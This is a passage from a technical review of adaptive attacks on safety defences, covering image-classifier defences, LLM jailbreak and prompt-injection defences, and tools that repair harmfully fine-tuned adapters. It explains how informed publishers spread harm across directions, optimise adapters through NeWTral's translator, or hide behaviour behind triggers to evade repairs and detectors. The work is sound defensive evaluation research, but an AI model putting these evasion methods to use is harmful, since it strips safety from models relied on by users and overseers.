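By 2020, nearly every new defence against adversarial examples came with an adaptive test, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these tests were good enough by attacking thirteen defences from leading conferences. They substantially reduced the measured robustness of all thirteen.

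The table lists seven of the cases. Unless otherwise noted, each percentage is the share of images that the defended network classified correctly under attack.

| Defence | Original test | New attack | What the original test missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An activation function that deliberately spoils gradients, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | The testers used no attack that could cope with the jagged gradients, and stopped after 20 to 40 steps |
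| A detector that adds noise to an image and checks whether the network's scores shift | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected | Standard attacks produce unusual scores, and no attack aimed for ordinary ones |
| A filter that compresses each image before classification | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Changing about 15 pixels is typically enough, as with no defence | The testers attacked the bare classifier and then filtered the results |
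| A new loss function for training | 24% | Under 0.5% | The attack still used the standard loss function, which suited the new network badly |
| A group of networks whose answers form an error-correcting code | 57% | Under 5% | A numerically unstable step ruined the gradients |
| A filter that masks random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35% | 15% | The attack did not average over the random masks |
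| A set of detectors with adversarial training, one for each class of image | 30% | 11% | The attack wasted effort on detectors that it did not need to fool |

In several of these cases, the original results already suggested that the attack was faulty. The group of networks that used an error-correcting code still scored nearly 40% when the attacker could change every pixel by half of its full range. Any classifier should fail at that distortion, so the attack could not have been working. The developers had taken this result as evidence that gradients were not the problem. In another of the thirteen cases, the developers had written their own version of a standard attack and left out one of its operations.

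Tramèr and colleagues found that testers often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that Tramèr and colleagues designed instead were consistently simpler. For example, one defence based its decision on four scores, but only one of them made much difference, so they attacked that one. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis.

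The image filter is the closest parallel to a repair tool. Its developers took adversarial images made for the unprotected classifier, passed them through the filter, and found that most no longer fooled the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked the filter and the classifier together as one function, and the defence then gave almost no protection. Most published repair tests have the same weakness as the developers' test, because the testers damage the model without taking the repair into account.

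### The same mistake with language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested twelve defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page. The defences included extra instructions to the model, further training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks that depend on a secret. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against a fixed set of old attack prompts or a general-purpose attack that used little computation.

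Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks in four ways: gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, a program that repeatedly modified promising prompts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They raised the attack success rate above 90% for most of the twelve defences. For one model trained to resist prompt injection, the rate rose from 2% on the fixed attacks to 96%. Of four filters, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

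Their results for a defence called MELON give a rough measure of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. MELON runs a model twice under different instructions and compares its actions. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time without being told how MELON worked, and 95% when the attacker knew the full design. Even the lower figure would have ruled out any claim of strong protection. Much of the original error therefore came from using weak attacks, rather than from attackers not knowing the design.

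These defences operate while a model is in use and don't change its weights, so the percentages don't measure how often repairs fail. The percentages do show that language-model researchers have repeated the testing mistakes made in research on image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues think testing is worse now than it was for adversarial examples a decade earlier.

### The objective for an attack on a repair

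To apply the method to repair, we write θ for the weights a publisher releases, R(θ) for the repaired model, H for a model's harmfulness (for example, its attack success rate) and U for its utility.

In a fixed attack, the publisher looks for the θ that maximises H(θ). Testers then apply the repair and report H(R(θ)). An informed publisher solves a different problem:

maximise H(R(θ)), subject to U(R(θ)) ≥ u,

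where u is the lowest utility that users would accept. The repair is now inside the maximisation. The publisher does not care how harmful the released weights are, only how harmful they become after the repairer has finished with them.

A publisher can change the weights by any amount as long as the repaired model remains useful, whereas an attacker in image research can change each pixel only slightly because the image must stay close to the original. If the repair includes a random choice, as NLSR's does, the publisher maximises the average of H(R(θ)) over the possible choices.

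An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a weight change consists of the pair (a, b), harm is a + 0.5b, and the repair deletes a. A publisher has three units to divide between a and b. A publisher who ignores the repair puts all three into a, where each unit does twice as much harm, but one who knows about the repair puts them into b, which the repair leaves unchanged.

| Weight change | Harm before repair | Harm after repair |
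|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), fixed attack | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 3), informed attack | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 6), informed attack with twice the change | 3 | 3 |

The repair would look perfect if it were tested only with the fixed attack. It removes none of the harm from the informed publisher's attack, though it forces that publisher to make a change twice as large to do the same harm. Before the repair, the informed attack of size 3 has a harm of 1.5, compared with 3 for the fixed attack, so someone who inspected only the released adapters would worry more about the fixed attack, even though the repair removes its harm.

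The repair works only if nothing it keeps can produce harm. In the example, that would be the case if b had no effect on harm. The utility requirement can also limit harm without eliminating it. Suppose each unit of b lowers utility by 5 percentage points, the model starts at 80%, and users will not accept less than 60%. The publisher can then raise b to at most 4, which limits the harm to 2. Such a limit is an achievement for a repair, but a tester can find it only by searching for the worst case.

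Each repair tool in effect relies on the claim about b that whatever the tool leaves in place is harmless. Fixed attacks show only where ordinary fine-tuning tends to put harm, not where else a publisher could put it, because ordinary fine-tuning is not designed to avoid the parts that the repair removes. The principal-component detector failed for the same reason. Its developers assumed that all attacks would leave traces where existing attacks did.

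How hard the informed attack is to run depends on the tool. Fixed formulas take little compute to apply, but if the repair is a training run, every evaluation of H(R(θ)) requires that run. Even this takes little compute with the single-example method. A search that follows gradients may stall at hard thresholds, like those in Safe LoRA and DG-Hard. This would be a new instance of obfuscated gradients, and a tester could mistake the stall for robustness.

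### Whether adaptive tests can be standardised

Adaptive testing is open-ended, which is a serious drawback. A developer cannot know when to stop, and a defence that faced a skilled attacker will look worse than one that faced a careless attacker. Nasr and colleagues say that their results are not comparable from one defence to another. A fixed set of attacks at least puts every defence through the same test.

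Researchers who study adversarial examples have tried to get both advantages. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes how AutoAttack, a collection of four attacks, became a popular benchmark in response to the 2019 checklist. AutoAttack has fixed settings, includes different kinds of attack, and automatically checks that they have run for long enough. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to choose the steps of an attack. Combined with a better choice of starting points, this method lowered the accuracy of all 12 defended models in their study further than AutoAttack had, which showed that AutoAttack had overstated the models' robustness.

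Yang and colleagues also found that an attack learned on some defences may not work on others built differently. They reduced this problem by holding some defences back during training, but they mainly studied adversarially trained models, which resemble one another more than repair tools do. Repair tools include projections, pruning rules and short training runs, which have little in common for a standard attack to exploit.

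A benchmark can instead standardise the attacker's resources and let the attacker choose the attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did this for defences of AI agents that browse the web. An automated attacker knew how each defence worked, had no access to its weights, and got ten rounds of feedback from it. The attacker's average success rate was about 92% against defences that developers had mostly tested with fixed attacks.

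Limiting an attacker's budget makes comparisons fairer, but surviving a limited attack does not show that a defence is secure in general. Athalye and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to restrict an attacker's computing power artificially, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no stronger than one that takes one second. The same applies to a repair that a publisher could defeat with a few more days of computation.

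Tests of different repair tools could use the same base models, harmful requests, scoring method, minimum utility u and amount of computation, but the attack would still have to suit each tool. Testers could then report the harm that remains after repair at several levels of attack effort, which would show whether the attack was still improving when they stopped. The results would still depend on the attacker's skill. On a selected set of defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants between them succeeded in all. A tool's developers are often best placed to find its weaknesses, and Nasr and colleagues recommend that they spend time trying to break it by hand.

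### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack and a failed one are not equally informative. If a tester finds weights θ* that remain harmful after repair, then

max H(R(θ)) ≥ H(R(θ*)),

where the maximum covers all weights that meet the utility requirement. The worst case is at least as bad as the one the tester found. No number of failed attempts gives a limit in the other direction, because the next attempt may do better. Only a proof could do that. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal for this reason: the defender has to show that no attack works, and the attacker needs only one that does.

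A single failed attack can be misleading, even when it was designed for the defence being tested. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, one of which measured how much a network's answers varied when parts of it were switched off at random. They designed an attack with full knowledge of this detector, but it still caught 60% of their adversarial images. The attack failed because the two parts of its objective were on such different scales that the search could not balance them. With a revised objective, the attack fooled the detector 98% of the time.

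A failed attack is better evidence when the testers can rule out such explanations. Tramèr and colleagues could not fully break the set of detectors in the last row of the table. The network still classified 11% of images correctly, or 37% with a second version of the defence. They believed these figures were close to the truth because both the defence and their attack were simple, and the defence showed no sign of obfuscated gradients. Doubling the attack's steps and restarting it ten times lowered the accuracy by only one percentage point.

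Some of these checks apply directly to repair. The informed attack should leave at least as much harm after repair as the fixed attack does, because an informed publisher could always release the fixed attacker's weights. If it leaves less, the search has failed. Testers should also weaken the repair gradually and confirm that the attack starts to succeed. If the attack still fails when the repair does almost nothing, the attack itself is faulty.

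Another check, whether an attacker without limits always succeeds, needs more care with repair tools. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always fool a classifier, so testers expect complete success. But no publisher could defeat a repair that discarded the entire weight change, even though that repair would be useless. A repair that resists every attack may have removed too much, so testers must also measure utility on the same repaired models. For models with public weights, the test must also cover further training after the repair, which the objective above leaves out.

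A successful attack shows that a defence fails under particular conditions, and it contradicts the developers only if they claimed security under those conditions. For example, NeWTral's developers exclude adapters optimised against the tool from their claim, so a successful attack with one would reveal a limit of the tool without refuting them. A defence that fails against some attacks can still be useful. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection because filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

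Fixed tests are easier to justify for repair tools than for image defences, because a careless publisher does not adapt to the tool. A test on ordinary fine-tuning therefore supports a claim about accidental damage. Developers who want to claim protection against malicious publishers also need to test against an attacker who knows the tool.

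## Repairs that edit the weight change, and attacks that reshape it

Projection, truncation and pruning tools remove part of the weight change, so a publisher who knows the method can try to put the harm in the part the tool keeps. Lee and colleagues tested this on their own simple truncation rule, a projection modelled on Safe LoRA, and a defence that freezes part of the model during fine-tuning. Their results are therefore better evidence about the ideas behind the published tools than about any one tool.

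### Removing the two strongest directions

The truncation rule, like DG-Hard, starts from the singular value decomposition of the weight change, here ordered from the strongest term to the weakest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each singular direction of the weight change responds to one pattern in the layer's input (v) and adds one pattern to its output (u), with strength σ. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 of these directions per matrix. The repair deletes the two strongest from every matrix. It needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, but no data.

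This is almost the reverse of DG-Hard, which keeps the strong directions on the assumption that they hold the new skill. Each rule may be right for its own case. If the training data is harmful, the new skill is answering harmful requests, and the strong directions will hold that skill. But a repairer who doesn't know what data an adapter was trained on can't tell which rule to apply.

Lee and colleagues first tried the repair after short training runs that changed only the attention matrices, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. They used four models and 5 to 100 harmful examples. Wherever the attack had worked, deleting two directions restored refusal to 100% on Tulu-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and to 76–100% on Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting two random directions never raised it above 26%. That control is weaker than it looks, because random directions hold less of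 the weight change than the strongest ones, so deleting them also removed less of it.

The repair also worked on other tests. Across 12 runs on three of the models, the average refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests returned to 94%, 81% and 82%, compared with 96%, 88% and 94% before the damage. The repaired models refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

It is less clear how much the repair harms legitimate skills. When 5% to 35% of the training data was harmful and the rest taught a task, deleting four directions restored refusal to at least 98%. The researchers also found the smallest deletion that repaired each of these adapters and measured how much of the task skill remained. The model kept 98% of its gain from fine-tuning when scored on how well it predicted reference answers, but 28% when scored on how closely its own answers overlapped with them.

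### Longer training and a spread-out attack

Two ordinary changes to the training, neither intended as an attack, weakened the repair on Llama-3.1-8B. When the adapter covered all seven of each layer's main matrices instead of four, refusal after repair fell from 99% of its original rate to 74%. With eight passes through the data instead of three, it fell to 35%.

The second result is a little surprising, because longer training concentrates the weight change in its strongest directions. The top two held about 50% of the change's energy (the sum of the squared strengths) after one pass and 60% after eight, so deleting them removed a larger share. But the whole change also grew to about three and a half times its earlier size, so going by these averages, the part the repair leaves behind roughly tripled. The repair deletes a fixed number of directions, regardless of how much damage lies outside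 them.

Lee and colleagues then designed an attack around the rule. During training, the attacker penalises any weight change in which one direction dominates, so the harm spreads across all the directions. The top two directions then held 15% of the weight change's energy, close to the 12.5% they would hold if it were spread evenly over 16 directions. In all three runs, the model refused at most 2% of harmful requests before the repair and none after it. Llama Guard rated 94% to 98% of the repaired model's responses unsafe.

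The spread-out weight change was less than 40% of the size of an ordinary one. What remained of it after truncation was also smaller, yet it removed refusal completely, which the remainder of the ordinary attack did not do. The outcome therefore depends both on how much of the change remains and on whether the remaining directions produce the harmful behavior, and here the attacker had made sure that they did.

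A second attacker applied the repair repeatedly during training, so that only harm that survived it could build up. This worked much worse. In one of three runs, the attack failed to remove refusal in the first place. In the other two, the repair brought refusal back to 72% and 94%. When the attacker trained against a stronger repair that deletes four directions, the model still refused 96% of harmful requests after training. If the researchers had tried only this attacker, they could have reported that top-two removal withstands an adaptive attack.

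### Projection compared with plain shrinking

The projection test used the same safety directions as Safe LoRA, with slightly different scaling. At its strictest setting, it projected the weight change in every matrix and reduced the change to 8% to 17% of its original size.

Any edit that removes so much of the weight change might restore refusal, regardless of which directions it removes. As a control, Lee and colleagues scaled each matrix's change down to the size left by the projection but kept its direction. The table gives refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B after training on 100 harmful examples and then applying each repair.

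| Attack | Energy in the top two directions | After top-two removal | After strict projection | After equal shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short, attention matrices only | about 69% | about 95% | 80–94% | 28–70% |
| Ordinary, longer, all seven matrices | about 60% | 26–66% | 88–96% | 48–78% |
| Spread across all directions | 15% | 0% | 94–98% | 94–98% |
| Repair rehearsed during training | 41% | 72–94% | 92–94% | 92–94% |

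Projection clearly beat shrinking against the ordinary attacks but did no better than shrinking against the two informed attackers. The first result means the safety directions contain some information about where ordinary fine-tuning does its damage.

These results don't show that projection survives an adaptive attack, because both informed attackers had prepared for truncation. An attacker preparing for projection would train within the directions it keeps, and the paper reports no such test. The spread-out change in the table was also the smallest in a series. With a weaker penalty, the attacker produced changes more than twice as large that still defeated truncation, and a larger change should be harder to shrink away.

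The table also doesn't show how much legitimate skill strict projection removes, because the adapters had learned only harmful answers. A useful adapter cut to 17% of its size or less might not be worth installing. At a more lenient threshold of 0.5, projection left refusal at 4% or lower after the ordinary attacks and 6% or lower after the spread-out one.

Safe LoRA has also had mixed results against other kinds of training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *HarmRLVR* that Safe LoRA lowered the average harm grade of a Llama model corrupted by reinforcement learning only from 4.96 to 3.33 on a five-point scale.

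### Detecting a change that the repair will miss

An evenly spread weight change looks unusual, so a repairer might hope to spot it. Lee and colleagues measured the spread with the participation ratio,

(Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴,

which is 1 when a single direction holds all the energy and 16 when sixteen directions share it equally. Dividing by the adapter's rank gives a score of at most 1. Among 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, the highest score was 0.55, while the spread-out attack scored 0.97. Weakening the attacker's penalty about 300-fold brought the score down only to 0.80. At every strength tested, refusal after truncation stayed below 6% of its normal rate. The attacker could not defeat the repair this way and also pass for harmless.

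But the detector missed most of the cases where the repair failed. Truncation failed to restore at least 80% of normal refusal in 14 of the 26 successful attacks on this model. With a threshold meant to flag no more than 5% of harmless adapters, the detector caught three of those 14, all spread-out attacks. Ten of the eleven it missed were ordinary fine-tunes, with scores well inside the harmless range.

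A publisher who knows about both the repair and the detector can therefore train for longer instead of using the more elaborate attack. This makes the attack less effective, since the model still refused about a third of harmful requests after eight passes and truncation. The detector's harmless examples all came from one instruction dataset and one base model, so its false-alarm rate on the varied adapters of a public hub is unknown.

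### Freezing the layers where refusal returns

NLSR and SLDR assume that researchers can locate refusal inside a model and protect or restore it there. Lee and colleagues tested the same assumption on a defence that acts during fine-tuning. In this setting, a company trains the model on a customer's data and can freeze certain layers, and the customer knows which layers are frozen.

They chose the layers with the experiment described earlier, which copies the original model's internal state into the damaged model. As the insertion point moves up through the network, refusal returns abruptly over a few layers, at around layer 15 to 17 of 32 on Llama-3.1-8B. The natural defence is to freeze every layer up to that point.

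The researchers froze those layers in each of six models and trained the remaining ones on 100 harmful examples. Refusal rates fell from at least 91% to no more than 4% on every model. They also tested SPPFT, a published defence that freezes a band of middle layers, on the four models for which its developers had identified such a band. Refusal rates ended between 0% and 19%, and freezing an equally wide band elsewhere protected the models about as well. SPPFT's developers had tested it on ordinary instructions and backdoor data, but not against an attacker who trains directly on harmful answers.

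Freezing the layers lowered the share of OLMo-2-13B responses that Llama Guard rated unsafe from about 90% or more to between 23% and 63%. Many responses were harmless without being refusals. Freezing the same number of layers at the opposite end of the network had almost no such effect, so location matters somewhat.

#### Why the location was not enough

The researchers repeated the copying experiment after the restricted attack and found that the damage had moved. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusal now returned only at layer 27 or 28. On the other five models, it returned between two and nine layers above the frozen part.

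The original attack had also changed the upper layers, but the copying experiment showed that those changes did not prevent refusal on their own. When the lower layers were frozen, training produced different changes to the upper layers that did prevent refusal. The copying experiment had correctly located the damage from the original attack, but it did not show where the next attack would do its damage, because freezing the lower layers changed the optimization problem.

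Another experiment in the paper suggests why an attack can work at so many places in the model. In an undamaged model, the researchers erased the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal, first across many upper layers and then across fewer. Erasing it at the last layer alone eliminated refusal. The signal has to travel from where it forms to the model's output, and an attacker can interrupt it anywhere in between. Lee and colleagues cite a precedent from research on editing facts in language models, where the layer in which tracing locates a fact is not the best layer to edit.

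Freezing all but the top one or two layers helps on some models. The two OLMo models kept between 33% and 96% of their refusals. The other four kept 13% or less, although Llama Guard rated almost none of Qwen2.5-14B's responses unsafe. When only the bottom four layers could change, the attack succeeded on all six models, so freezing a band of middle layers can't be enough to stop it.

#### Where freezing works

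Freezing the lower layers protected against small amounts of harmful data. After training on five harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests with its lower layers frozen and at most 5% with no layers frozen. Freezing the same number of upper layers as a control left refusal at 16% to 24%, so the protection depended on which layers were frozen. Llama's protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by twenty-five. OLMo-2-7B still refused at least 95% after twenty-five, while Tulu-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B kept only part of their refusals. The results for the other two models are uninformative, because the control protected Yi-1.5-9B nearly as well and the small attacks failed on OLMo-2-13B even without a defence.

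The researchers also mixed harmful examples into legitimate training data for Llama-3.1-8B. With 5 harmful examples in 100, freezing kept the refusal rate at 74% to 92%, compared with 10% or less without it, and the model learned its task almost as well. With 15 in 100, the refusal rate dropped to between 8% and 14%. Freezing therefore protects the model when a customer's data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but not when the customer can choose how many to include.

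### Five checks

Lee and colleagues propose five checks for any defence that relies on having located safety in a particular place:

- **Tell the attacker.** Test against someone who knows which layers or directions the defence protects.
- **Report a range.** Give the amount of harmful data at which the defence fails, as well as an amount at which it works.
- **Score harmless requests.** A repair can raise refusal by making the model refuse nearly everything.
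- **Beat a matched control.** Compare the defence with an equally large edit that ignores the supposed location, such as plain shrinking.
- **Give the defender something to observe.** The defender needs a signal that shows when the repair has failed.

The first and third largely repeat lessons from adversarial examples. The matched control is the most useful addition for repair tools, because an edit to the weights can work just because it is large. NLSR clearly beat a control of roughly this kind, and Antidote barely did.

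The paper's attackers used at most 100 harmful examples, all from one dataset, and the researchers ran the adaptive attacks against truncation, the projection test and the detector only on Llama-3.1-8B. How often such defences fail across models is still an open question.

### Harm in random directions

Repairs that filter directions assume that harm needs particular ones. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, tested this by giving an attacker almost no choice. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful data but restricted the change in each matrix to a single term,

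ΔW = baᵀ,

where a is a random vector fixed before training and only b can change. Each matrix can then react to just one random pattern in its input. They ran eight trials with different random vectors. In every trial, the share of harmful responses ended above 65%, only slightly below the 68% to 74% that ordinary fine-tuning on mixed data produced in the same paper.

All eight weight changes worked, which is the most important finding. They had almost nothing in common, with cosine similarities below 0.01, but this follows from the design. The overlap between two such changes is (bᵢ·bⱼ)(aᵢ·aⱼ), and two random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly always close to perpendicular.

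A repair that deletes harmful directions needs a reasonably complete list of the directions that can carry harm. If every random choice yields a new one, no list will be complete. The spread-out attack on truncation also exploited the large number of harmful directions.

The implications are less direct for Safe LoRA, a repair that keeps only approved directions, because it filters the output side of a weight change, which Lu and colleagues left free. Their "single direction" also allows many adjustments, since b has one adjustable number for every output of the matrix. If the adapters covered every linear layer, as in the paper's main experiments, each trial had more than a million numbers to adjust.

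Even so, a projection must keep enough of the weight change to preserve a useful skill. If small random spaces keep turning out to contain a harmful solution, a developer needs some reason to believe that the preserved space doesn't. The published tests of Safe LoRA and CSULoRA don't provide one, because they used fixed attacks.

Limiting the size of the weight change does not solve the problem either. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues penalised distance from the original weights during harmful training. The share of harmful responses still rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance stayed at about 0.9. Harmless training without the penalty moved the weights by more than 2, so a harmful adapter can be smaller than a harmless one. Lu and colleagues propose constraining the model's final internal state during fine-tuning, which can't help someone who has downloaded a finished adapter.

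### SaLoRA with and without harmful data

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, also restrict directions during fine-tuning, but by a rule that is close to the opposite of Safe LoRA's. They run about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the original model and record each layer's output. If U contains the strongest directions in that output, they set

C = I − UUᵀ

and train an adapter whose contribution is CBA instead of BA. The matrix C removes anything that lies along the recorded directions, so the adapter cannot write over the features that the model uses when it refuses. Safe LoRA favours the directions in which safety training moved the weights. SaLoRA forbids the directions that are most active on dangerous requests. The contrast suggests that researchers haven't yet settled which directions are the safe ones.

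The SaLoRA experiments used only harmless data for fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary LoRA training raised the share of unsafe responses from 1.4% to 11.7%. Repairing that adapter with Safe LoRA brought the share down to 8.5%, and training with SaLoRA from the start kept it at 2.9%.

Li and colleagues, a different group, tested SaLoRA on two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, in a survey comparing defences across the stages of fine-tuning. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, both models refused 99% of harmful requests. Under a fixed attack in which 5% of the examples were harmful, the attack success rate was 84% on Llama and 88% on Qwen, compared with 96% and 94% for ordinary LoRA. They conclude that SaLoRA is suited to preventing unintended safety loss but is not a complete defence against strong attacks.

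Layer freezing was also tested with 5% harmful data and largely worked. But 5% means 5 harmful examples in a dataset of 100 and 250 in a dataset of 5,000. The comparison is only suggestive because the defences and models differ, but a claim that a defence tolerates a given percentage of harmful data means little without the dataset size.

### Repairs for accidents

Developers of these tools can fairly respond to the spread-out attack by saying that they built the tools for accidental damage. SaLoRA's results on harmless data and the freezing results at low doses support this response.

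Saying that a repair is meant for accidents is a poor answer to its failures after ordinary training. A careless publisher may well adapt all of a model's matrices or make eight passes through the data, and either choice weakened top-two removal considerably. A developer who claims to repair accidents should therefore specify how much harmful data, how much training and which parts of the model the claim covers. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the right number of directions to delete also varied between adapters, from one to four, and the statistics they tried did not predict how many each adapter needed.

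Within these limits, the repairs are useful to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own data, knows how it trained the model and can check the result. Freezing and SaLoRA suit a fine-tuning service whose customers are honest but don't inspect every example. Truncation or projection can help someone who downloads an adapter from a publisher they believe is well-meaning but may be careless. They offer little assurance about an adapter from an anonymous publisher on a public hub, because the person repairing it can't tell from the weights whether the publisher was careless or designed the adapter to get past the tool.

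The repairer can, however, test the repaired model. In these experiments, fifty test prompts were enough to reveal that the repair had failed, because nearly every response to a harmful request was unsafe after the spread-out attack and the repair. An attack like this therefore works only against repairers who run the tool without testing the result. To pass the test as well, a publisher has to hide the harmful behavior until after the test, for instance behind a trigger.

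## Repair by a trained network, and a publisher who optimises against it

Projection and truncation tools follow a hand-written rule, whereas NeWTral, the downloadable tool for correcting adapters, learned its rule from pairs of adapters trained with and without safety examples. Its developers also gave a publisher a copy of the finished tool and measured how much harm the publisher could get past it, which is a rare test in this field.

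### How NeWTral turns an unsafe adapter into a safer one

Arazzi and colleagues chose eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry, and about ten public datasets for each. On every dataset they trained two LoRA adapters, one on the field's questions and answers alone, and one on the same material plus safety examples. The difference between the two adapters shows what the safety examples changed. In each field they set two adapters aside for testing and used the rest to train NeWTral.

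The part of NeWTral that learns this difference is called the translator. It takes one of an adapter's thin matrices at a time, unrolled into a long list of numbers x, and outputs a corrected list T(x). Matrices of the same shape recur in every layer, so a single adapter supplies dozens of training examples, and each shape gets its own sub-network. In the simplest version, training minimises

‖T(x) − x_safe‖²,

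where x_safe is the same matrix from the safely trained adapter. Prompts and refusals play no part in this stage. The translator learns only from weights.

NeWTral contains two translators. The "surgical" one learns to move weights along a straight path from the unsafe version to the safe one, and changes little else. The "aggressive" one is a plain feed-forward network that tends to pull all adapters towards one generic safe region, which makes them safer but erases much of what made them experts. A small router then mixes the two outputs for each matrix:

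T(x) = (1 − g) · T_surgical(x) + g · T_aggressive(x).

The router sets g, a number between 0 and 1, from simple statistics such as the mean, spread and size of the matrix's entries. Its estimate of how much correction a matrix needs correlated with the true amount at 0.85.

The output is an adapter of the same shape as the input. The user installs it as usual, with no training data and no training. On Qwen2.5-7B, correcting one adapter took 565 seconds, while retraining it with safety data took 1,033 seconds. However, each base model needs its own translator, and a translator made for a base model does not carry over to the chat version.

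### Results against publishers who ignore it

After repair with NeWTral, the attack success rate ranged from about 7% on Llama-3.1-8B to 23% on Qwen2.5-72B. The table averages the paper's results over all seven models. Three automatic judges scored attack success.

| Repair | Attack success rate | Similarity to the unrepaired expert's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 100% |
| SaLoRA, adapted to finished adapters | 70% | 98% |
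| Safe LoRA | 54% | 66% |
| Surgical translator alone | 30% | 95% |
| Aggressive translator alone | 13% | 67% |
| NeWTral, both with the router | 13% | 88% |

The router is clearly worth having, since it matches the aggressive translator on safety and loses much less of the expertise.

The last column, the paper's measure of retained knowledge, shows how closely the repaired model's answers to harmless expert questions resemble the unrepaired model's. It does not measure whether the answers are correct, so 88% does not mean that the repaired model gets 88% as many questions right. Arazzi and colleagues used two measures of similarity in meaning, and the table averages them. One stayed above 80% even for the aggressive translator, whose answers scored only about 50% on the other.

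Arazzi and colleagues also tried NeWTral on 14 adapters that other people had published on a public hub. The share of harmful responses fell for 12 of them and rose for the other two, by 4 and 6 percentage points. Over all 14, it fell from 49.2% to 34.9%, a reduction of less than a third, compared with about four fifths in the main experiments. Out of 1,000 responses to misuse prompts, the repair changed 207 from harmful to safe and 61 from safe to harmful.

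None of these publishers had prepared for NeWTral, so adaptive attack doesn't explain the weaker result. The developers say that the main limit on which adapters NeWTral can handle is the shape of their matrices, because an adapter of a different rank doesn't fit the sub-networks. They were able to convert such an adapter to the expected rank, but had only one to test.

### Whether a fixed correction could do the same

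Arazzi and colleagues argue that linear repairs fall short because safety requires a different weight change in each field. They calculated the ideal correction for each pair of safe and unsafe adapters by taking the difference between their weights, then compared these corrections across fields. The cosine similarity was 0.028, so the change that makes a medical adapter safe is almost unrelated to the change that makes a legal one safe.

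This rules out a repair that adds the same correction to every adapter, but it is weaker evidence against projection. Safe LoRA multiplies a weight change by a fixed matrix, so what it removes depends on the adapter. If two adapters had unrelated weight changes, the cosine between their corrections could also be close to zero.

The measured attack success rates are better evidence against the linear tools, but the comparison favours NeWTral. SaLoRA is designed for use during training, and the version in the table is a makeshift filter for finished adapters. Safe LoRA normally compares a chat model with its base model, but in these tests the researchers gave it the safe version of the adapter to work from instead. That is more help than a real user would have, but Safe LoRA was not designed for that setting.

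### A publisher who holds the translator

Section 4.9 of the NeWTral paper contains the most direct test of an informed publisher. The publisher has a full copy of the translator, keeps its weights frozen, and optimises the adapter through it, judging each version of the adapter by the result after repair. This is the informed publisher's problem set out earlier, with the repair inside the maximisation.

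Without any repair, the adapter led the model to answer 82.5% of harmful questions. After NeWTral corrected the ordinary version of the adapter, the model answered 2.5%. After NeWTral corrected the version that the publisher had optimised against it, the model answered 85.0%. The repair had stopped working altogether. (The gap between 82.5% and 85.0% is too small to conclude that the repair made matters worse.)

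The publisher's optimisation removed only 48.9% of the correction, but the harm came back in full. Similarly, in Lee and colleagues' spread-out attack on truncation, a smaller remaining weight change did more harm because the attacker had shaped it. In both cases, how much a repair changes the weights is a poor guide to how safe the result is.

The experiment also suggests that NeWTral's specific correction made the adapter safer, since harm returned when the publisher cancelled part of that correction. If merely disturbing the weights were enough to lower attack success, the particular correction would not matter much.

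These figures show that such an attack can succeed completely, which is enough to reject a claim that NeWTral withstands an informed publisher. They come from one adapter, so they don't show how often the attack would succeed, or how much effort it would take on other models.

#### Why the developers exclude this publisher

Arazzi and colleagues limit their claim to publishers who did not take NeWTral into account. The researchers played such publishers themselves to produce all the training pairs, so the training data included no adapters built to mislead the translator. They call the adaptive publisher the tool's sharpest limit and state that NeWTral does not defend against one.

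This limit is reasonable for adapters already on public hubs, because their publishers uploaded them before the tool existed and cannot have optimised against it. It is harder to accept for new adapters, because as more people use NeWTral, malicious publishers have more reason to download it and optimise against it.

The attack did leave a trace. One cosine similarity was +0.53 for the ordinary adapter and −0.78 for the optimised one, and a repairer might use a gap like that as a warning. Arazzi and colleagues did not build a detector based on it. Such a detector would need its own adaptive test, as did the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated.

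### Why a differentiable repair helps the attacker

A function is differentiable if small changes in its input produce smooth, predictable changes in its output. Neural networks are built to be differentiable because training depends on it. The calculation that let the developers train the translator also lets a publisher predict how the repaired adapter would respond to any small change in the released one.

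Suppose a translator halves a single weight and adds 1, so a harmful weight of 10 becomes a safe 6. The publisher wants the output to be 10, which is 4 higher. The translator's slope is ½, so raising the output by 4 requires raising the input by 8. The publisher therefore releases a weight of 18, and the translator turns it into the harmful 10.

A real adapter has millions of weights and the slopes change from place to place, so the publisher takes many small steps instead of one. If L measures how far the repaired adapter is from what the publisher wants, the chain rule of calculus gives

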